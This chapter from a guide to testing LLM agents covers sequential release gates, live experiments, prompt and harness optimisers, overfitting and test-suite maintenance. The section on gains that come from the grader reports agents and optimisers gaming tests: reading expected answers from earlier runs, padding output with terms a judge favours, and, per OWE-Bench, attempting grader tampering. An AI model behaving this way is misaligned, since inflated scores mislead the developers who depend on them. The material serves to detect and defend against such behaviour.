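AgentAssay, the testing tool that Bhardwaj described in March 2026, uses sequential testing and gives one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above a threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the threshold is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive result, because the interval runs from 79% to 96%. The same 90% rate over 200 trials is just enough to pass.

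Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and programming. Sequential testing took 78% fewer trials than a fixed test (22 instead of 100). But the agents passed every trial, so this reduction is close to the largest possible. For an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, the formula gives a reduction of about 46%.

He also claims that comparing behaviour detects changes that pass rates miss. AgentAssay reduces each trace to 14 numbers, covering such things as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. If $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$ are the averages for the old and new versions over $n_b$ and $n_c$ trials, the test statistic is

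$$T^2 = \frac{n_b n_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar f_b - \bar f_c)^\top S^{-1} (\bar f_b - \bar f_c),$$

where $S$ describes how much the numbers normally vary from run to run, and together with one another. A large $T^2$ means that the versions differ by more than this normal variation would explain.

Bhardwaj reports that this comparison detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass rates, which couldn't fall because every agent passed every trial. He left experiments with planted faults that make an agent worse for a later version of the paper, so the results show that the method can detect differences, but not that it detects harmful ones. The evidence is also limited to three scenarios, and Bhardwaj, the paper's only author, was testing his own tool.

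Different behaviour is not necessarily worse. If the new refund agent opens the order before the customer's profile and writes shorter replies, $T^2$ may be large even though customers get the same refunds. Blocking the release would then be a mistake, but a large $T^2$ is a good reason to read some traces from both versions. Reading them could reveal, for instance, that the agent now looks up every order twice and costs more to run.

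AgentAssay's largest advertised saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces without running the agent. This method can't show whether a new version of the agent is worse, because the new version has no stored traces yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing for regressions requires fresh runs of the new version.

### Rules for releasing a new version

A release gate is a rule that decides whether a new version may go live. Requiring every test to pass is too strict for an agent, as the earlier example of 20 decisions showed. If an agent passes each of 40 regression tests 98% of the time, this rule would block $1-0.98^{40}$, or about 55%, of versions in which nothing had changed. Developers would soon learn to rerun the suite until it passed, which could also let a real fault through.

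Repeated trials make a better rule possible:

| Rule | Unchanged versions blocked | Chance that a case triggers the rule if its success rate falls to 50% | If it falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial per case, block on any failure | 55% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 trials per case, block if any case fails at least 2 | 34% | 96% | 50% |
| 8 trials per case, block if any case fails at least 3 | 2% | 86% | 20% |

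The last rule suits the shop best because it rarely blocks a harmless change and usually detects when a case breaks badly. It would miss most smaller declines in a single case, so the shop also has to compare the versions across the whole suite.

Testing each case for a statistically significant fall in pass rate is less practical. If each test had a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, about two of 40 unchanged cases would be flagged by chance. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. With 40 cases, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00125 for any fall to count as significant, so a case that used to pass all eight trials would have to fail at least seven.

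The shop could combine four rules:

1. If the agent takes a forbidden action in any trial, such as issuing a refund before the identity check, the release stops until somebody has read the trace. A high average doesn't make up for paying a stranger.
2. If any regression case fails at least three of its eight trials, the release stops.
3. The new version can go live automatically only if the confidence interval for the change in the suite's score rules out a fall of more than three points. At 98% and 320 trials per version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so this is a realistic demand.
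4. In all other cases, a person decides, after more trials if necessary.

The third rule requires evidence that the new version is not much worse. Requiring only "no significant fall" would reward weak testing, because a suite with very few trials almost never detects one. AgentAssay's gate likewise has three results: release, block, or send to a person when the evidence is inconclusive or the tests cover too little.

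The team should write down its rules for judging a change before it sees the results. Nguyen did this for three changes to a coding agent. One of them raised the score by 4.1 points on new tasks, with a one-sided p-value of 0.04. Nguyen had set the threshold at 0.025, so the change did not count as confirmed. Without a threshold set in advance, it would have been easy to decide afterwards that 0.04 was good enough.

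How a team chooses its regression tests also affects the gate. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM and Red Hat that automatically fills regression suites with quick tasks that passed in an earlier run. This saves work, but a single pass can be luck. If an agent always passes 30 tasks and passes 20 others half the time, one run would put about 40 tasks in the suite, and the same agent would fail about five of them on the next run.

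### A working pipeline

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) shows how these ideas work in daily development at Explyt, which makes a coding assistant. The test suite built there has 16 programming scenarios, each run with a relaxed simulated user and a rude one, for 32 sessions in total. Code checks the results where possible, and model judges score five other qualities, such as how well the agent followed instructions and used its tools. The average of the six scores is a quality index from 0 to 100.

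The suite runs nightly and weekly, or whenever a researcher starts it. The system compares the current version with an earlier reference run and notifies the maintainers if it finds a significant drop. Judges also compare the two versions' sessions side by side and point to the evidence, so a developer can go straight to the relevant step in the trace.

To measure the noise, Podivilov and colleagues ran one unchanged agent five times. The quality index averaged 67.3 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so two runs of the same version could easily differ by two points. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.7. Individual sessions varied a lot even though the average was stable. Of the 32 sessions, 15 passed the code checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 passed in some runs but not others. A gate that required every session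 to pass would have blocked this agent in all five runs.

In one weekly run, the side-by-side review exposed a bug that crashed the assistant when it made several tool calls at once. The bug left little trace in the final answer, and the version that crashed did better on four of the review's five aspects, so scores alone would probably not have revealed the problem. The judge found the bug because it could read the full session, including the error that ended the run. This is only one example, but it's a good reason to read traces even when a new version scores higher.

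### Comparing versions on live traffic

A version that passes every gate may still do worse with customers, because test cases never match their requests exactly. In the process that Gretz and colleagues describe, a new version must first pass an acceptance test with real agents and tools. After release, the team compares it with its predecessor on live traffic, which no recorded trace fully matches. The monitoring company Datadog has added experiments that compare versions of an agent on production traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

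The most reliable method is to assign customers to the old or new version at random during the same period. If the shop replaced the old version in December and compared the results with November's, it might mistake the holiday rush for an effect of the new version. Each customer should keep the same version throughout, or the new version may have to continue a conversation that the old one mishandled.

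A live experiment can measure things that a test environment can't, such as whether customers write again a week later because their money hasn't arrived. But customer satisfaction can be an unreliable measure. An agent that approves forbidden refunds may get better ratings, and the customer with the closed card thanked the agent for a refund she never received. So staff should check a random sample of sessions from both versions against the shop's records.

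Live experiments are also slow for a small shop. Suppose 2% of sessions lead to a complaint and the shop wants to detect a rise to 3%, with the same error rates as before. Each version needs about 4,170 sessions. With 2,500 sessions a month split equally between the two versions, the experiment would take more than three months. If the new version did raise the rate to 3%, it would cause about 42 extra complaints in that time.

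The shop can limit the damage by sending only 5% of customers to the new version at first, keeping the refund limit and identity check in the tools themselves, and making it easy to switch back. A 5% share is only about 125 sessions a month, enough to reveal a serious breakdown but not a small rise in complaints. The shop should set stopping conditions in advance, and use a sequential test if it plans to check the results daily.

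## Improving the agent against its tests without overfitting

A release gate checks one change at a time, but a team trying to raise its agent's score tests dozens of changes on the same cases and keeps those that do well. Each choice fits the agent more closely to those cases. The agent is overfitted if its score rises on them but not on other requests.

Adding a sentence to the instructions for every failed case overfits them to the tests, and programs can now do this much faster than people. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), describes a loop in which a language model edits its own instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that the edits don't break anything else. A single pass is a poor reason to stop, because it may be luck. If an agent passes a case 30% of the time and none of the edits helps, testing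 ten edits once each will still produce at least one pass 97% of the time. Mullen and Gunderman recommend tracking batches of runs.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves prompts, the written instructions a language model receives, without changing the model. It works in six steps:

1. Split the cases. A feedback set provides failures to learn from, and a validation set serves only to choose between prompts. The program scores the starting prompt on every validation case.
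2. Pick a prompt to improve. For each validation case, the program finds the prompts with the highest score. It drops any prompt that another one beats overall without doing worse on any case. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more cases.
3. Run that prompt on a few feedback cases and collect the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
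4. Rewrite the prompt. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong and proposes a new version.
5. Run the new version on the same few cases. If it does no better, the program discards it. Otherwise it scores the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget of runs is used up, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

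Step 2 keeps prompts with unusual strengths. For example, a prompt that scores badly overall stays in the pool if it is the only one that handles closed bank cards, and a later rewrite can build on it. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on separate test questions from 53.0% to 65.2%. But a variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 36.9% to 28.2%. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on held-out maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. That result comes from one optimisation run, so a second run might not do as well.

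### When a coding agent edits the software

Newer systems also rewrite the agent harness, the software around the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a folder with the code, scores and traces of every earlier version. The coding agent decides what to read, then writes a new version. A typical run tests about 60 versions. On a text classification task, the best version scored 56.7% on the search cases, but the version the researchers selected scored 48.6% on the test set. The test questions may have been harder, but only the test score estimates how well the selected version handles new questions.

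*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent overfitting during the search for a better harness. In each round, the agent attempts 50 development tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reports where its harness hindered it. The system keeps only the reports that the traces support. It changes the tools and other code in one copy of the harness, and the instructions and memory in another. It then keeps the copy that scores higher and adds useful changes from the other. It bans any edit that names a particular task or test, or that is triggered by words found only in particular tasks.

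The researchers then ran the results on 450 tasks that the system had never seen. They also tested an earlier system called AHE.

| Version | 50 development tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass with only the ban | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| With the agent's reports added | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| With separate editing and merging added | 66.0% | 60.4% |

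AHE's gain on the held-out tasks was only about a third of its gain on the development tasks. Adding the agent's reports raised the development score by four points but lowered the held-out score by almost three, so a team with only the development tasks would have called the change an improvement.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It used AHE's method with 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Rewriting the harness left the average test score of three models unchanged at 63.2%. In another experiment without access to the benchmark's tests, letting a model make five attempts and choose its favourite raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the rewritten harness scored 67.4%. Rewriting did help in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, rewriting the harness during each game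 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5, but the aim there was to do well on that one game.

The gains may depend on how much help the model needs from its harness. Zhang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, which probably left more for the harness to fix. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had four models each rewrite their own harness. On held-out tasks, two gained about five points, one gained less than two, and one scored lower than before. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports held-out gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but its rule for accepting edits apparently also checked the held-out tasks, so those tasks weren't an independent final test.

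A higher score may also reflect greater reliability rather than new abilities. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Elicitation or Expansion?* that an optimised harness raised single-attempt success on a legal task by 25.1 points, of which 21.0 came from cases the old harness had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. Greater reliability would still be valuable to the shop, because a customer gets only one attempt.

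### Why the best of 20 versions looks better than it is

Choosing the highest score exaggerates quality even if no version has learned anything about the cases. Suppose an optimiser produces 20 equally good versions of the refund agent, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and scores each once on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best version will appear to score about

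$$0.70 + 1.87\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.82.$$

The team would see a gain of 12 points that doesn't exist. With 400 tasks, the best version would appear to score about 74%.

The errors are independent if each version gets its own random tasks. If all versions share one set, differences in difficulty affect them all alike, and the best version's score is exaggerated less. For example, if every version always passes 30 of the 50 tasks and passes each of the other 20 a quarter of the time, the average is still 70%, but the best version appears to score about 78%.

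In practice, versions of an agent differ in quality, so picking the highest-scoring one does find improvements, but its score overstates them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this for the prompt optimizer GEPA on two classification tasks. The validation score overstated the true gain by 7.2 and 10.5 points with 64 validation cases, and by 1.4 and 4.6 points with 256. The gain on new cases was no smaller with 64 validation cases than with 256, so the larger set made the estimate more accurate but did not produce a better prompt.

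### Gains that come from the grader

An optimiser can also raise the score by exploiting faults in the tests. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several cases from months of optimising prompts in production, mostly for reviewing contracts:

- An agent that could read files from earlier test runs found the expected answers in them and scored 100%. Without that access, it scored 68.1%.
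- An optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that a model judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts.
- A data error marked a contract without the required tax clauses as acceptable. To agree with this label, the optimiser deleted the agent's correct rules about tax.

These cases come from one author, with small suites and mostly single runs, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports that agents tried to raise their scores without doing the intended work in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) on long engineering tasks. Tampering with the grader never helped, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight of the 38 attempts still earned some credit, which the researchers removed. These trials did not use an optimiser to select agents by score. An optimiser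 could make such behaviour more common by keeping versions that earn credit this way.

### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it can reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases, run rarely | Gains limited to the development cases | Developers can't learn from these cases |
| Fresh cases from production | Requests that the suite doesn't represent | Each case needs records, a checker and a review |
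| Several wordings of each request | Instructions that depend on a particular phrase | Three wordings triple the number of conversations |
| Tests of the opposite behaviour | An agent that now pays or escalates too readily | Up to twice as many cases |
| Reading traces of new successes | Passes for the wrong reason | An expert's time |

A held-out set loses its value if the team keeps using it to choose between versions. If the team runs five versions, each with a true pass rate of 70%, on 50 held-out tasks and reports the best result, that version will appear to score about 77%. The team should pick one version first and then run the held-out set once.

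Related cases belong in the same set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) assigned each topic to only one of the training, validation and test sets. Likewise, if the case about the kettle delivered 30 days ago is in the development set, the case about the one delivered 31 days ago should be too.

Small held-out sets detect only large problems. In Wahi's largest suite, scores rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, which is some evidence of a real gain. His other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so each case counted for 12 to 25 points of the score. He uses no held-out set for suites of fewer than 20 cases.

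How much the optimiser can see also affects overfitting. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), the gap between validation and held-out accuracy widened as the optimiser saw more of the validation material. Optimisers that saw the questions quoted them in their code, mostly in comments. But hiding everything would slow progress. When Lee and colleagues withheld traces from their coding agent, its best search score was 41.3%, compared with 56.7% with traces. A reasonable compromise is to show the optimiser full traces of development cases and reveal only the total score from the held-out set.

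Xu used fresh tasks in every round and limited the lines of code each round could add, starting at 500 and ending at 100. In earlier runs without the limit, the harness had ended up with rules that worked only for individual tasks.

Wahi also adds a case that no agent can pass without cheating. At the shop, this could be a refund request where the test requires an amount that appears nowhere in the records. The team leaves this case out of the pass rate and checks whether the answers have leaked if an agent passes it.

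### Full scores and old cases

A test suite is saturated when an agent passes every case, because a better agent can't score higher. This can happen quickly. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Noronha and colleagues found that 66% of 300 expert-written office tasks were easy for Claude Opus 4.6.

An agent can also get a full score because the test suite is out of date. If customers start paying with gift cards and no test case includes one, the score stays at 100% however badly the agent handles them. So the team should regularly check whether the suite covers the types of failure in recent traces.

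What to do with a case depends on why it has stopped being useful:

- Retire it if the feature or rule no longer exists, or if another case tests the same thing.
- Harden it if the agent always passes but customers still run into that type of failure. A customer with two similar orders could become one with four.
- Replace it if the correct result has changed.

AutoGym, a task generator by Noronha and colleagues, makes tasks harder for skills on which agents succeed more than 80% of the time, and easier for skills on which they succeed less than 30% of the time. A test suite needs only the adjustment that makes tasks harder.

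Any such change creates a new version of the suite, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. For example, with Claude Opus 4.6, Lee and colleagues' harness scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues' starting harness scored 69.9% on version 2.1. The newer version contains repaired tasks, so we can't tell from these scores which harness is better. A team should record the suite's version with every score and run the current agent on both versions when it switches.

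Regression suites and capability suites need different target pass rates. Anthropic recommends keeping regression suites near 100%. A fall to 70% in one of these would be an emergency. *AI Evals* warns that a team passing every test is probably not challenging its system enough, and suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. That advice suits capability suites, which can't show further improvement once the agent passes every test. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate suites for quality and regressions. In a combined score, a newly broken refund task could cancel out progress on a difficult request, hiding both changes.

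### Who owns the suite

Somebody has to decide when a case is wrong, out of date or too easy. *AI Evals* recommends giving the final say on quality to one expert who understands the users. At Descript, the product team defines the criteria for model judges. The shop's head of support could decide which results are correct and which cases to retire, while an engineer maintains the test environment.

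The person tuning the agent shouldn't be able to change a required result on their own, since that is the easiest way to turn a failure into a pass. They also shouldn't see the held-out cases. Wahi enforces these limits in software. The model that drafts a change can't apply it and is never given held-out material.

### Six months of the refund agent's suite

After adding partial refunds, the shop has 31 regression cases and one remaining capability case. The team adds 14 recent failures to the capability set, bringing it to 15, and holds out 20 cases from other sessions. These numbers are invented.

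| Month | What the team does | Regression suite | Capability suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creates the held-out set | 31 cases, 99% | 15 cases, 40% |
| 2 | Tries 20 prompts from an optimiser | 31 cases, 99% | 15 cases, 63% |
| 3 | Replaces an overfitted instruction | 31 cases, 99% | 15 cases, 60% |
| 4 | Extends the return period to 45 days | 31 cases, 86% before corrections, 99% after | 15 cases, 72% |
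| 5 | Moves 10 cases to the regression suite and adds 10 harder ones | 41 cases, 99% | 15 cases, 93% before the exchange, 47% after |
| 6 | Retires 5 near-duplicates and collects new held-out cases | 36 cases, 99% | 15 cases, 55% |

In month 2, the capability score rises by 23 points, but the held-out score only rises from 64% to 65%. The team reads traces of the new successes and finds the cause in an instruction the optimiser added, which has the agent ask which item is faulty "if the customer mentions a toaster". The team changes the instruction to apply whenever several orders fit the request. In month 3, the capability score falls slightly, while the held-out score rises to 73%. That is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to confirm a gain of this size.

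In month 4, the return period increases from 30 to 45 days. Four regression cases then fail because they require the agent to escalate requests made at 31 days, and these failures are easy to notice. The matching cases at 30 days still pass, so the score doesn't show that they no longer test the limit. The head of support moves the 30-day cases to 45 days and the 31-day cases to 46.

The drop from 93% to 47% in month 5 comes entirely from swapping the test cases, since the agent hasn't changed. Months 1 and 6 also used different cases, so comparing their scores of 40% and 55% doesn't show whether the agent improved.

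By month 6, the held-out set has influenced two decisions, so the team moves its cases to the development set and collects 20 new ones from recent sessions. The team adds the 45-day rule to the month 1 agent's instructions, then runs that agent and the current agent eight times on each new case. The month 1 agent passes 61% of trials and the current agent passes 78%, a gain of 17 points. If the gain varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average gain is about 7 points. The agent has almost certainly improved on requests like these, although the true gain could be anywhere from 3 to 31 points.
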